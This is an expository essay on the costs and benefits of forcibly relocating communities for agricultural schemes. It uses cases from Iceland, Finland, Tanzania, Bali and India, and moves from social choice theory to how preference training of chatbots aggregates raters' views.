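*The Gift of Moving* (2022), by Emi Nakamura, Jósef Sigurdsson and Jón Steinsson, studies the 1973 eruption on the Icelandic island of Heimaey and treats which houses the lava destroyed as random. Families who lost their houses had been similar to those whose houses survived, but they were about 15 percentage points more likely to leave the island permanently. For people under 25 at the time, leaving because of the destruction nearly doubled their later yearly earnings and added more than three years of education. Older people became slightly worse off.

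The estimate divides the average gain in earnings among young people whose houses were destroyed by the share of them who moved because of the lava. Suppose, using invented figures, that they later earned 3,000 dollars a year more on average than their neighbours, and that only 15 in every 100 moved because of the lava. If losing a house affected earnings in no other way, those 15 account for the whole gain, which is 3,000 ÷ 0.15 = 20,000 dollars a year each. The method therefore measures the effect of moving on people who moved because of the lava, and would overstate it if losing a house also led those who stayed to study harder.

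The gain is surprising because Heimaey was relatively prosperous. Nakamura and her co-authors think it arose because people's talents differ. A fishing town suits a child who would make a good skipper, but a child who would make a good lawyer may earn far more elsewhere. Kymlicka argues that a culture gives its members meaningful options, but a small community can also keep some members from the options that suit them best.

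In a larger case, Finland resettled about 430,000 people, more than a tenth of its population, after ceding territory to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Displaced farmers received land and help to start new farms. *Habit Formation and the Misallocation of Labor* (2022), by Matti Sarvimäki, Roope Uusitalo and Markus Jäntti, found that these farmers had higher incomes in the long run than comparable farmers who did not have to move. Many had left agriculture for better-paid work. The paper's explanation is that people grow attached to the place and way of life they know, and so pass up better incomes elsewhere. Once the war had broken that attachment, the displaced farmers had less reason to stay in farming.

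This is a serious challenge to the assumption that breaking up a community always leaves its members worse off. But higher earnings are not the same as higher welfare. If a farmer knows he could earn more in the city and stays anyway, the income he gives up is a rough minimum for what staying is worth to him. After a forced move, he may earn that extra income and still have lost something he valued more. A defender of the move can reply that people often don't know what they would gain by moving, and may be glad of the change once they have adapted. Both arguments are plausible, and wage records can't show which is right for a particular person.

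Earnings are also a poor guide to how losses differ between people. On Heimaey, the young gained while their parents lost a little. A father who keeps his family in the valley to stay near his neighbours and his ancestors' graves may be putting his own interests ahead of his daughter's, even if he believes he is protecting her inheritance. An agency that used one average loss for all 5,000 residents would miss this conflict within families.

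### Why the outcomes differ

| | Kariba | Heimaey | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Mostly uncleared land, soon overcrowded | Home, or other towns in a prosperous country | New farms, with growing industry nearby |
| Help received | Famine relief until farms were ready | Payment for destroyed houses | Replacement land |
| Chance to return | None | Yes | None after the war |
| Later incomes | A fishing boom, then lasting poverty | Much higher for the young, slightly lower for older people | Higher for farmers |

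Where people moved probably explains most of the difference in income. Icelanders and Finns moved within economies that were growing quickly and needed workers, whereas most Tonga had to farm poorer soil in a district with few other jobs. Replacement land also gave Finnish farmers something to live on, or to sell, while they looked for better work.

Whether displacement is permanent seems to matter less for income than some anthropologists suggest. *Development and Dispossession* (2017) distinguishes displacement for development from displacement by war or disaster, partly because people cannot return to a valley flooded by a reservoir. The displaced Finns could not go home either, but they still earned more. Permanence matters more for losses that earnings don't measure, such as the loss of graves, shrines and a familiar landscape.

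The people of Heimaey did not choose the eruption, but afterwards they could decide whether to use their compensation at home or elsewhere. Those with most to lose by leaving could return, and so could anyone who tried the mainland and disliked it. Forced resettlement removes that choice, so it moves the people who will do badly along with those who will do well.

A community that decides to move can still struggle. In 2025, Human Rights Watch described how the people of Walande, in Solomon Islands, had moved to the nearby mainland after storms and rising seas made their small island unsafe. They led the move themselves and stayed together, but the sea now threatens their new site too, and salt water has damaged land where they grow food. Residents' control over a move helps preserve their community, but it cannot make up for a shortage of safe, fertile land.

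The Icelandic result also supports Plan A less strongly than it first appears, because the young people who gained left a town that still exists. The valley's agency could offer scholarships, travel money and help finding work to any young resident who wanted to leave. Those whose talents suit the city could then earn more there, while their parents kept their neighbours and fields. Any who were disappointed by the city could return to the village.

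## Whether overriding communities produces more food

A planner could accept that moving people harms them badly and still choose Plan A if the grain relieves enough hunger. But the plan's 8,760 extra tonnes a year are a forecast, as are the global gains that land-use optimisers calculate. Governments have often reorganised farmers in the hope of larger harvests, so we can compare such forecasts with past results.

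James Scott, an American political scientist, explained in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) why these projects so often disappoint. Officials need facts they can count and compare, so they favour straight boundaries, permanent villages and fields of a single crop. Farmers rely on practical knowledge that suits one place and is hard to write down. In a legend that Scott retells, Squanto, a Native American, told settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a date in an almanac, that rule adjusts to a late spring. Officials who replace farmers' habits with a standard calendar may lose such knowledge without learning that it existed.

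Scott thought the worst planning disasters happened where officials had great faith in scientific progress and enough power to impose their plans on people too weak to resist. He did not conclude that all planning fails.

### Villagisation in Tanzania

In the 1960s many rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to form *ujamaa* (roughly, "familyhood") villages, where they would farm together and the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water. At first he insisted on volunteers. *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson, 1975) quotes his warning that five unwilling members could ruin the efforts of 15 willing ones.

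In November 1973 Tanzania's ruling party decided that every peasant should live in a village within three years. Scott estimated that at least 5 million people moved. *The Political Economy of Agricultural Development in Kenya and Tanzania* (Johnston, 1989) describes how officials rounded up families at short notice, drove them to sites several miles away and sometimes destroyed their old houses. Few of these villages farmed collectively, so for most people the main change was where they lived. Many had to walk further to their fields and to collect water and firewood, and they overworked the soil close to the village.

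Tanzania had imported little grain in the 1960s. Johnston gives these figures for net imports of maize, rice and wheat:

| Period | Net grain imports (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 1966/67 | 13 |
| 1973/74 | nearly 450 |
| 1974/75 | about 270 |
| 1975/76 | about 190 |
| Late 1970s | about 100 |
| 1980/81 | about 390 |

It is tempting to blame villagisation for the peak, but the timing doesn't fit well. Only the start of the compulsory campaign fell in 1973/74, and imports dropped over the next two years, while millions of people were moving. State purchases of food crops had also been falling since 1970/71. (Imports depend on what a government can afford as well as on the harvest, so they are an imperfect guide to either.)

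Drought in 1973–74 was certainly part of the cause. Its effects are hard to separate from those of villagisation, because the government used drought relief to attract people to the planned villages. The political scientist Göran Hydén called the drought a "blessing in disguise" for the state. *Political and Economic Origins of African Hunger* criticises treating drought as a sufficient explanation for famine. Raikes, in *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania*, disputed parts of another scholar's attack on Tanzanian policy, but thought few would deny that farm policy had contributed to the shortfall of 1974–75.

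Low prices are another explanation for the fall in state purchases. The state grain board paid farmers poorly, and it offered a single nationwide price for maize regardless of transport costs, which discouraged deliveries from farms near the capital. Farmers responded by selling elsewhere. Johnston cites an estimate that about three quarters of marketed maize went through unofficial channels from the 1970s to 1984. State purchases therefore fell partly because farmers avoided the board, and the harvest may have fallen much less.

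Nobody has reliable totals for the harvest. A study from the United Nations University reports that land under cereals, roots and pulses grew from 2.75 million to 4.46 million hectares between 1975 and 1980, and that food-crop yields rose, partly because villagisation had brought tractors to little-used land. Yet it also describes a collapse in food output per person. Another United Nations University study estimates that food crops grew by 5 per cent a year between 1972 and 1980, faster than the population, but still attributes the country's poor performance to state policy. These accounts are difficult to reconcile. They don't clearly show that villagisation produced the larger food supply that would have justified the force, and they are weaker evidence of a self-inflicted famine than Scott's readers might expect. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues found in *State Building in a Diverse Society*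 that the policy also led to a lasting increase in national identity.

For anyone building an optimiser, it matters whether the main fault was poor information or coercion. Satellites and soil sensors could correct some of the simplifications Scott describes. Johnston quotes Raikes's argument that coercion itself produces bad policies, because officials who assume peasants are stubborn treat their objections as part of the problem. After villagisation, Tanzania fined or imprisoned farmers who broke rules on weeding and minimum acreage. An agency with such powers could easily mistake obedience for evidence that its planting schedule works.

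### Water temples in Bali

Rice farmers in Bali share rivers that run down steep volcanic slopes. Farmers who use the same water source belong to an association called a *subak*, which usually has 50 to 400 members (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017, *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*). Subaks that draw on the same weir or spring share a temple, and a larger temple may unite a dozen or more subaks along one stretch of river. The temple beside the crater lake at Batur ranks above them all, and its priests settle disputes and advise on new canals. Elected subak leaders meet at the regional temples every year to agree on when each group will plant.

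The timing of planting affects both pests and water supply. If neighbouring farmers harvest together and then flood or rest their fields, insects and rats have nothing to eat. A coordinated fallow can hold pest losses to about 1 per cent of the harvest, whereas pests can take more than half under continual cropping. But if too many farmers plant together, they all need water at once, and those downstream run short.

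The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the economist John Miller analysed this as a game between two farmers. Suppose each could harvest 10 tonnes in ideal conditions:

- If they plant at different times, pests cost each of them 2 tonnes. They harvest 8 and 8.
- If they plant together, the upstream farmer takes all the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses 3 tonnes. They harvest 10 and 7.
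- If they plant together and the upstream farmer gives up water worth 1.5 tonnes of rice, they harvest 8.5 each.

The downstream farmer would refuse the second arrangement, although it produces more in total than the first. Both farmers prefer the third arrangement to planting separately. The threat of pests gives the upstream farmer a selfish reason to share his water.

In the early 1970s the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties with fertiliser and pesticides, reached Bali. The new rice matured quickly, and government policy required farmers to replant straight after each harvest instead of following the temple calendar, according to *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*. More crops a year should produce more rice on a single field, but across a watershed the fallow periods disappeared, pests multiplied and farmers competed for water. By the 1980s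 Balinese rice yields were falling, according to the Santa Fe Institute. Lansing told development officials that the temple rituals managed water and pests, but they continued with the policy, according to *SBE Nuggets*, published by the US National Science Foundation, which funded his research.

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer then built a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers, which they published in 1993. Rainfall set the flow of water, and each subak's planting schedule determined how much water it needed and when. Rice grew if it had enough water. Pests multiplied wherever there was rice and spread to neighbouring fields. The model subtracted losses from water shortages and pests to calculate each subak's harvest.

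Lansing and Kremer tried several scales of coordination, from one schedule for everybody to a separate schedule for each subak. The single schedule did badly because of water shortages, and the separate schedules did badly because of pests. Coordinating in groups about the size of the real temple networks worked best.

They also tested whether farmers could find this arrangement without a central planner. Each simulated subak started with a random schedule, compared its harvest with its neighbours' each year, and copied the schedule of the most successful. After a few simulated years, groups with shared schedules had formed, much like the temple networks, and yields had risen close to the model's maximum. No subak needed to know the flow of the whole river, because its neighbours' harvests reflected local water and pests.

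In the follow-up, Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, asked whether such copying leaves a visible pattern on the land. Their simpler model used the rule

harvest = best possible harvest − pest losses − water losses

Pest losses fall as more nearby farmers adopt the same schedule, and water losses rise as more farmers across the area adopt it. When farmers in the model copied successful neighbours, patches of synchronised fields formed whose sizes followed a power law, with many small patches and a few very large ones. Aerial images of real terraces showed a similar pattern. The simulated harvests also approached the Pareto front, so no farmer could gain much more without another losing. *Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Gandica, Lansing and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the pattern using a method from physics, with an exponent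 of about 2, so patches twice as large are roughly a quarter as common.

Matching a pattern is weaker evidence than watching farmers make decisions, because many processes produce power laws. *Utilizing Remote Sensing to Analyze Land Usage and Rice Planting Patterns* (2023) calls the 2017 result "not entirely conclusive" and proposes using radar and optical images to track the crop cycle. The 1993 result is also sensitive to assumptions about how pests spread and how farmers make choices. Brooks and colleagues add that the models start with subaks and synchronised planting already in place, so they don't explain how either began.

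Historians disagree about who created the system. Galesic's *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* presents the temples as a success for farmers organising themselves, but other scholars argue that royal elites shaped and controlled irrigation. Temple ritual is expensive for households, and some upstream farmers still take extra water. But even if kings designed the system, abandoning its schedules damaged harvests.

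The best confirmation came from the Asian Development Bank, which had reason to defend the new policy because it had financed irrigation works in Bali. In its 1988 audit, the bank acknowledged that ignoring the traditional system had done significant harm. Many farmers went back to coordinated planting but kept the faster-growing rice, the useful part of the reform, which they could have grown without abandoning the temples.

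An optimiser could have found a good schedule too, if its designers had included the movement of pests between fields. Lansing and Kremer's model shows that a computer can represent the problem. The officials of the 1970s lacked the farmers' understanding of what such a model should include.

### New seed on existing farms

Across the developing world, however, the Green Revolution greatly increased yields and incomes. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that new crop varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, and that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have left income per person in developing countries 17 per cent lower in 2010. Breeders released improved wheat and rice in the 1960s but improved varieties of some other crops much later, so when a country benefited depended partly on which crops grew well there. The paper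 uses these differences in timing to separate the effect of the new varieties from that of good government.

The gains also saved lives. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) studied about 600,000 births and estimated that modern varieties reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 deaths per 100 births, with larger effects in poor households. These results count against reading Scott as a general case against outside experts. They don't directly support Plan A, however, because most farmers planted the new seed on land they already worked.

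Johnston describes how cotton production in Tanzania's Geita District rose by 60 per cent between 1964 and 1967, before villagisation. Plant breeders had produced varieties that resisted a common insect and a bacterial disease, and a campaign against tsetse flies had opened new land. Families from crowded districts nearby moved to Geita voluntarily.

Merging land, sometimes against villagers' wishes, can also raise output. Between 1750 and 1830, Parliament enclosed many English parishes, replacing shared fields and commons with compact private farms. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2022) found that this raised crop yields and made landholding more unequal. Enclosure required the consent of those who owned most of the land, so poorer villagers could lose their grazing even if they objected. This is good evidence that overriding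 a community sometimes produces more food, though most of the villages survived.

Land can also be consolidated by agreement. A 1949 Japanese law let farmers merge small, irregular paddies into larger ones if two thirds of them consented, although this saved labour more than it raised yields. In China, output grew when the government returned farming decisions to households. Justin Yifu Lin (1992) estimated that the end of collective farming accounted for about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984.

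The agency in the valley should therefore compare its scheme both with doing nothing and with better farming on the same land. Suppose the present harvest is again 2 tonnes per hectare and new seed raises it by 44 per cent. The real gain could be much smaller if farmers there already use improved varieties. Under Plan B, the seed would go to the 1,168 hectares that the scheme leaves alone.

| | Plan A | Plan B with new seed | New seed only |
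|---|---|---|---|
| Extra grain per year (tonnes) | 8,760 | 6,284 | 2,570 |
| People who must move | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

With new seed, Plan A is best only if the agency would give up less than 0.62 tonnes a year to spare one person from moving, and leaving everyone in place is best if it would give up more than 3.71 tonnes. Without new seed, those thresholds were 0.876 and 5.256. Both thresholds are about 29 per cent lower with new seed, which weakens the case for moving people even though the scheme is as productive as before.

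### Hunger without a shortage of food

Even an accurate forecast of how many tonnes of food a scheme would produce doesn't show how much hunger it would relieve. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen examined what he called entitlements, the food that people can obtain legally by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from the state. A farm labourer's entitlement is roughly the daily wage divided by the price of food. If a day's wage buys 4 kilograms of rice and the price quadruples, the same wage buys 1 kilogram, even if the shops hold as much rice as before.

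Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above its level in 1941, when there was no famine. He estimated that the 1943 famine killed about 3 million people. Military and other wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and rural wages had not kept pace. Iliffe, in *Famine in Zimbabwe, 1890-1960*, describes people starving outside well-stocked grain stores in Bengal because they had no money. In Bangladesh, food supply per person was higher in 1974 than in the years on either side, but floods had put farm labourers out of work, and many starved.

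The economist Peter Bowbrick disputed the Bengal figures, arguing that Sen had relied on bad crop statistics and missed a much larger shortage. Sen's account leaves room for supply to matter, and it also covers families who starve because their own crops fail. Garcia and Spitz (1986), in *The Roots of Catastrophe*, likewise traced vulnerability to drought mainly to how a society is organised, but accepted that drought itself needs study.

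Food production fell sharply during China's famine of 1959–61, but Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that rural areas which produced more food per person had higher death rates. The state set grain quotas according to expected harvests and demanded a larger share from productive regions. When harvests fell short, officials could not adjust the quotas quickly enough, and farmers in those regions had too little left. An optimiser that allocated grain from forecasts could make the same error if nobody had the authority to correct it during the season.

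Plan A could increase hunger in a similar way while raising output. Suppose the 5,000 residents now grow all their own food and lose it when the agency clears their land. If the agency sells most of the extra grain to breweries and well-fed city customers, and only a tenth reaches people who would otherwise go short, the plan feeds 4,000 of those people and leaves the 5,000 residents without food. Under an objective measured in tonnes, this would be a gain of 8,760 tonnes.

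Production still matters because, over many years, larger harvests can lower prices and raise farm incomes. This is partly how the Green Revolution helped people who never planted the new seed. But a planner who wants to reduce hunger has to estimate who will benefit from the higher incomes and lower prices, and who will lose the food they grow now.

### Land deals and dams

Large land deals offer a more recent test, because investors often promised to turn underused land into productive farms. Maria Cristina Rulli and Paolo D'Odorico (2014) estimated that the land that investors had acquired could feed 300 to 550 million people if modern methods raised yields to their potential, compared with 190 to 370 million otherwise. These are estimates of potential output, which many projects never reached.

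The World Bank's *Rising Global Interest in Farmland* (2011) found that farming had started on only 21 per cent of the deals that investors had announced. Some of those deals were very recent, so that figure alone is not a fair measure. In 2016 the Land Matrix, an independent monitoring project, reported that more deals were operating, but investors were cultivating only about 6.4 million of the 26.7 million hectares they had contracted for agriculture.

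If the agency cleared the whole valley and farmed only a quarter of it, the 730 hectares in use would produce 2,190 tonnes more than before. The other 2,190 hectares would lie idle and lose their present harvest of 4,380 tonnes. The valley would then produce 2,190 tonnes less than it does now, and the agency would have to farm 40 per cent of the cleared land just to break even. (Where investors take land that nobody was farming, idle hectares don't reduce the harvest in this way, although herders may still lose pasture.)

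Projects that do operate can help their neighbours. In Mozambique, Klaus Deininger and Fang Xia (2016) found that small farmers near new large farms adopted better practices and used more purchased inputs, but did not expand their fields or sell more of their crops. In Tanzania, Raoul Herrmann (2017) found higher incomes among households that supplied or worked for large sugar and rice businesses. A family that supplies a company keeps its land, so it can fall back on its own crops if the company fails.

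The conflict is hardest to avoid with irrigation dams, because engineers can build them only in certain places and the reservoir has to flood somebody's land. In *Dams* (2007), Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande used the slope of rivers to separate the effects of large dams in India from other differences between districts. Downstream, farm production rose, harvests depended less on rainfall and rural poverty fell. Handing out better seed could not have produced the same gains. In the districts that contained the dams, production barely changed, poverty increased and people living near the dams received little compensation for their losses.

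The valley's grain scheme doesn't depend on a unique site in the same way, so the agency can test its forecast on a small scale. It could rent 100 hectares from willing farmers for several seasons, run half as a mechanised farm and give the owners new seed for the other half. The difference between the two harvests would show what moving people could add much more accurately than a forecast that compares the scheme with the valley's present yields.

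## Whether the preferences of different communities can be combined

A trial on rented land could settle how much grain the scheme would add. People could accept that figure and still rank the three plans differently, so the agency would need a method for combining their rankings into one decision. Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies such methods, grew out of eighteenth-century arguments about voting. Its main results concern what a method can achieve with rankings alone and what other information it needs to achieve more.

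### A vote that goes round in a circle

Suppose three groups care about the outcome: the valley's 5,000 residents, a city of 40,000 people who would eat the grain, and 3,000 herders who graze animals on the edge of the valley.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | C | B | A |
| City | A | C | B |
| Herders | B | A | C |

The residents want to stay where they are. People in the city want Plan A, the full scheme, but would rather build nothing than Plan B, which needs the same expensive canal for much less grain. The herders want the canal because their animals could drink from it, but Plan A would take more of their grazing land than Plan B.

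If each community has one vote and the agency compares the plans in pairs, the valley and the city choose C over B, the valley and the herders choose B over A, and the city and the herders choose A over C. Whichever plan the agency picks, two of the three communities prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785.

Holding the votes one after another hides the problem without solving it. If C faces B first, C wins and then loses to A. If B faces A first, B wins and then loses to C. If A faces C first, A wins and then loses to B. The plan that enters last always wins, so an optimiser that kept the majority's choice from each pair could return any of the three, depending on the order in which it generated them.

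The cycle disappears if the agency gives each person one vote. The city has 40,000 of the 48,000 votes, so its ranking prevails on every pair and Plan A wins. If the agency instead counts each of the valley's five villages as a community, the villages hold five of the seven votes and Plan C wins. The winner changes even though everyone's preferences stay the same. Counting people treats individuals equally but lets a city outvote its neighbours every time, while one vote per community gives a herder about 13 times the influence of a city resident. Choosing the unit of counting is therefore a value judgement, although it may look like a technical detail.

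### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings could avoid such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form. With communities as the voters, they are:

- The method works whatever rankings the communities submit.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
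- If every community prefers one plan to another, the final ranking puts that plan higher.
- No single community gets its way on every pair of plans regardless of what the others want.
- The final order of any two plans depends only on how the communities rank those two against each other.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options, even though each condition seems modest. Giving each community one vote produces a cycle, which the conditions forbid. Giving each person one vote avoids a cycle here, but only by letting one community, the city, decide everything.

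The Borda rule, which the Pittsburgh food charity used, breaks the last condition. With two points for a first place and one for a second, all three plans score 3. Suppose the agency adds Plan D, which moves 3,000 people. The valley ranks the four plans C, B, D, A; the city ranks them A, C, B, D; and the herders rank them B, A, D, C. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, Plan B now scores 6, Plans A and C score 5, and Plan D scores 2. No community ranks Plan D above third, and each ranks the original three plans in the same order as before, yet adding Plan D breaks the tie in favour of Plan B. Whoever chooses the plans on the ballot can therefore influence the result without changing how anyone ranks the original plans.

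Voters can manipulate the Borda rule too. If the city reported A, D, C, B instead, Plan B would drop to 5 points and tie with Plan A. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

One way out is to stop requiring the method to work for every possible set of rankings. The plans fall on a line from C through B to A by how many people move. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The valley and the herders fit this pattern, but the city does not because it ranks the middle plan last. If a cheaper canal led the city to rank the plans A, B, C, Plan B would beat both others. There is some evidence that discussion can bring preferences closer to this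 pattern, which is a good practical reason to let groups talk before they vote.

Discussion will help less when people are dividing something up. Suppose three districts vote on how to share 8,760 tonnes of grain and each wants as much as possible. An equal split gives them 2,920 tonnes each. Two districts can vote to exclude the third and take 4,380 tonnes each. The excluded district can then offer one of them 5,000 tonnes and keep 3,760 for itself, and the districts can keep forming new majorities in this way without end. Much of food policy consists of such divisions, and Sen (1999) warned in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent in these cases.

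Communities could also grade plans as good, acceptable or terrible instead of ranking them. If the agency orders plans by their median grade, it can satisfy versions of all five conditions. But this works only if "terrible" means much the same to a herder as to a city clerk, so it requires some comparison between people.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Arrow had excluded comparisons of one person's gain with another's loss. Many economists of his time thought such comparisons meaningless because they agreed with Lionel Robbins that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". A ballot therefore records that the residents prefer Plan C to Plan A, but not whether they would be inconvenienced or destitute.

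Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility can be avoided by comparing how well off different people are. Measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another, on that person's own scale, is not enough. But the agency only needs to know who is worse off than whom, not by how much. It could then choose the plan under which the worst-off person does best, which meets all of Arrow's requirements. If it can also compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, it can add them up as a utilitarian would.

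Comparisons of different people's gains and losses do not have to be exact. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans, although nobody can measure either. He also argued against relying on votes alone to judge welfare, because they leave out people who don't vote and don't record how well off anyone is.

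Asking people how satisfied they are has a different weakness. Sen pointed out that people in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what they cannot have. In a survey, the poorest villagers could then appear to mind losing their land least. Sen preferred to compare what people are able to do, such as eat well or avoid preventable illness. An agency can check much of that without asking anyone to rate their happiness.

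### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational planner must add up individual welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain his argument through choices under risk. We can treat each community as one person and score its worst plan 0 and its best 100. If the valley's residents think Plan B for certain is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of Plan C, their best, and a 30 per cent chance of Plan A, their worst, then Plan B scores 70 for them. Economists call this score a utility.

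Harsanyi assumed that each person's evaluation of gambles follows the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and that the planner's does too. He also assumed that if a gamble is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. To see how these lead to addition, imagine two ways of tossing a coin over a new well. On the first, heads gives a well to both the valley and the herders, and tails gives a well to neither. On the second, heads gives one to the valley and tails gives one to the herders. Each group has a 50 per cent chance of a well either way, so the two tosses must be equally good overall:

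½ × value of both + ½ × value of neither = ½ × value of valley only + ½ × value of herders only

Suppose one fair coin toss decides whether both groups get wells or neither does, and another decides which one of the two groups gets them. If the two tosses are equally good and having no wells counts as zero, giving wells to both groups is worth the sum of giving them to each group alone. An egalitarian can object that the tosses are not equally good, because the first always treats the groups alike and the second always leaves one of them without wells.

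If the assumptions hold, the planner's ranking must follow a weighted sum:

overall score = w₁ × valley's score + w₂ × city's score + w₃ × herders' score

The theorem does not determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that they can also disappear into the choice of scale, since scoring the valley from 0 to 300 has the same effect as tripling its weight. Suppose the groups' scores are as follows:

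| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0 | 70 | 100 | |
| City | 100 | 0 | 40 | |
| Herders | 60 | 100 | 0 | |
| Sum | 160 | 170 | 140 | B |
| Sum with the valley's scores tripled | 160 | 310 | 340 | C |
| Sum with the city's scores doubled | 260 | 170 | 180 | A |

Any plan can win, depending on how each group's preferences are scaled, even if no group changes its ranking or its attitude to risk. Scoring every group's preferences from 0 to 100 is neutral only if the residents' stake in keeping their homes is as large as the herders' stake in getting Plan B instead of Plan C.

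The 0-to-100 scale also shifts when new options appear. Suppose the optimiser proposes a Plan F that would divert the herders' river. The valley and the city both score it 50, but it is so bad for the herders that their scores for the other plans now bunch near the top of the scale, at 80 for C, 92 for A and 100 for B. Plan F totals only 100 and nobody wants it, but adding it changes the other totals to 192 for A, 170 for B and 220 for C, so the winner changes from B to C.

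Sen's point about rough comparisons applies here. If the city and the herders keep their original scores and the agency multiplies the valley's by k, Plan B wins whenever k lies between about 0.86 and 2. As with the weights for tonnes of grain, the agency only has to establish that the right figure lies in that range, and evidence about what each group stands to lose can help.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

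Sen and the economist John Weymark denied that Harsanyi had justified utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote Sen as calling Harsanyi's theorem "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it describes a planner's ranking in a convenient mathematical form without showing what the numbers measure. Greaves separates two complaints in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

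One complaint is that utility derived from gambles may not equal well-being. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, for example, adding up utilities makes the planner a prioritarian rather than a utilitarian. The other is that the theorem gives only a weighted sum, whereas utilitarians want everyone's well-being to count equally.

Greaves answers the complaint about gambles by arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before economists began to study choice under risk, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one and did not mistake one quantity for another. Greaves accepts the complaint about weights, which matters more to the agency. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the weights are equal if swapping levels of well-being between people always leaves an outcome equally good. This principle is attractive, but to apply it the agency must already be able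 to say when a herder and a clerk are equally well off.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) add that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend well to the framework most economists now use, in which probabilities represent each person's own beliefs. That framework fits the valley better, because people there may disagree about the harvest forecast. Residents might support a scheme because they expect it to fail after they have collected their compensation, while the city supports it because it expects success. At least one group would be wrong about the facts, so their agreement is a weak reason to go ahead.

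### Totals, worst-off groups and products

Suppose the agency can put an average member of each group on a common scale of well-being. It still needs a rule for combining the scores. It could choose the plan with the highest total, the plan whose worst-off group does best, or the plan with the highest product of the groups' scores. The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, and it heavily penalises a plan if any group scores close to zero.

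| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 20 | 45 | 50 | |
| City | 90 | 30 | 40 | |
| Herders | 50 | 80 | 35 | |
| Total | 160 | 155 | 125 | A |
| Worst-off group | 20 | 30 | 35 | C |
| Product | 90,000 | 108,000 | 70,000 | B |

These are the same three rankings that produced the voting cycle, and each rule now selects a different plan. (The table gives each group equal weight. Weighting by population would strengthen Plan A's lead on the total.)

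Measurement errors also affect the rules differently. If the agency accidentally doubled the valley's scores, the total rule would switch from A to B. The worst-off rule would switch from C to A, the plan the residents like least, because the error makes them look better off than they are. The product rule would still choose B, since doubling one group's scores doubles every plan's product. The product rule is therefore attractive when nobody trusts comparisons between groups.

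But the product rule depends on what level of well-being counts as zero for each group. If the agency set the city's zero at 25, the products would become 65,000 for A, 18,000 for B and 26,250 for C, and Plan A would win. In bargaining, zero usually means what each side gets if there is no agreement, which here is Plan C. Plans A and B each leave at least one group worse off than Plan C, so the rule would exclude both, and this seemingly technical choice of baseline would give every group a veto.

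### How preference training combines people's answers

Developers of AI systems face the same problem whenever they train one model on many people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Software fits a single score that predicts these choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect one shared scale, apart from random error:

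chance of choosing x over y = eˢ⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (eˢ⁽ˣ⁾ + eˢ⁽ʸ⁾)

where s(x) and s(y) are the scores of the two answers. If the raters in fact belong to groups with different values, and the software doesn't know who belongs to which, it has to merge them somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted score then ranks options by how often each wins against a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda rule in another form. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random.

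In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American school pupils on applying to university. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer pupils may lose their best chance of paying for a degree.

A planning model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 80 city raters would each have one more point of well-being under Plan A than under Plan C, and 20 residents would each have 28 fewer. Plan A's total is 480 points lower, but it wins 80 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. If the raters instead came equally from the valley, the city and the herders, each plan would win half of its comparisons, and the software would give all three plans the same score, just as it would if nobody cared which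 one the agency chose.

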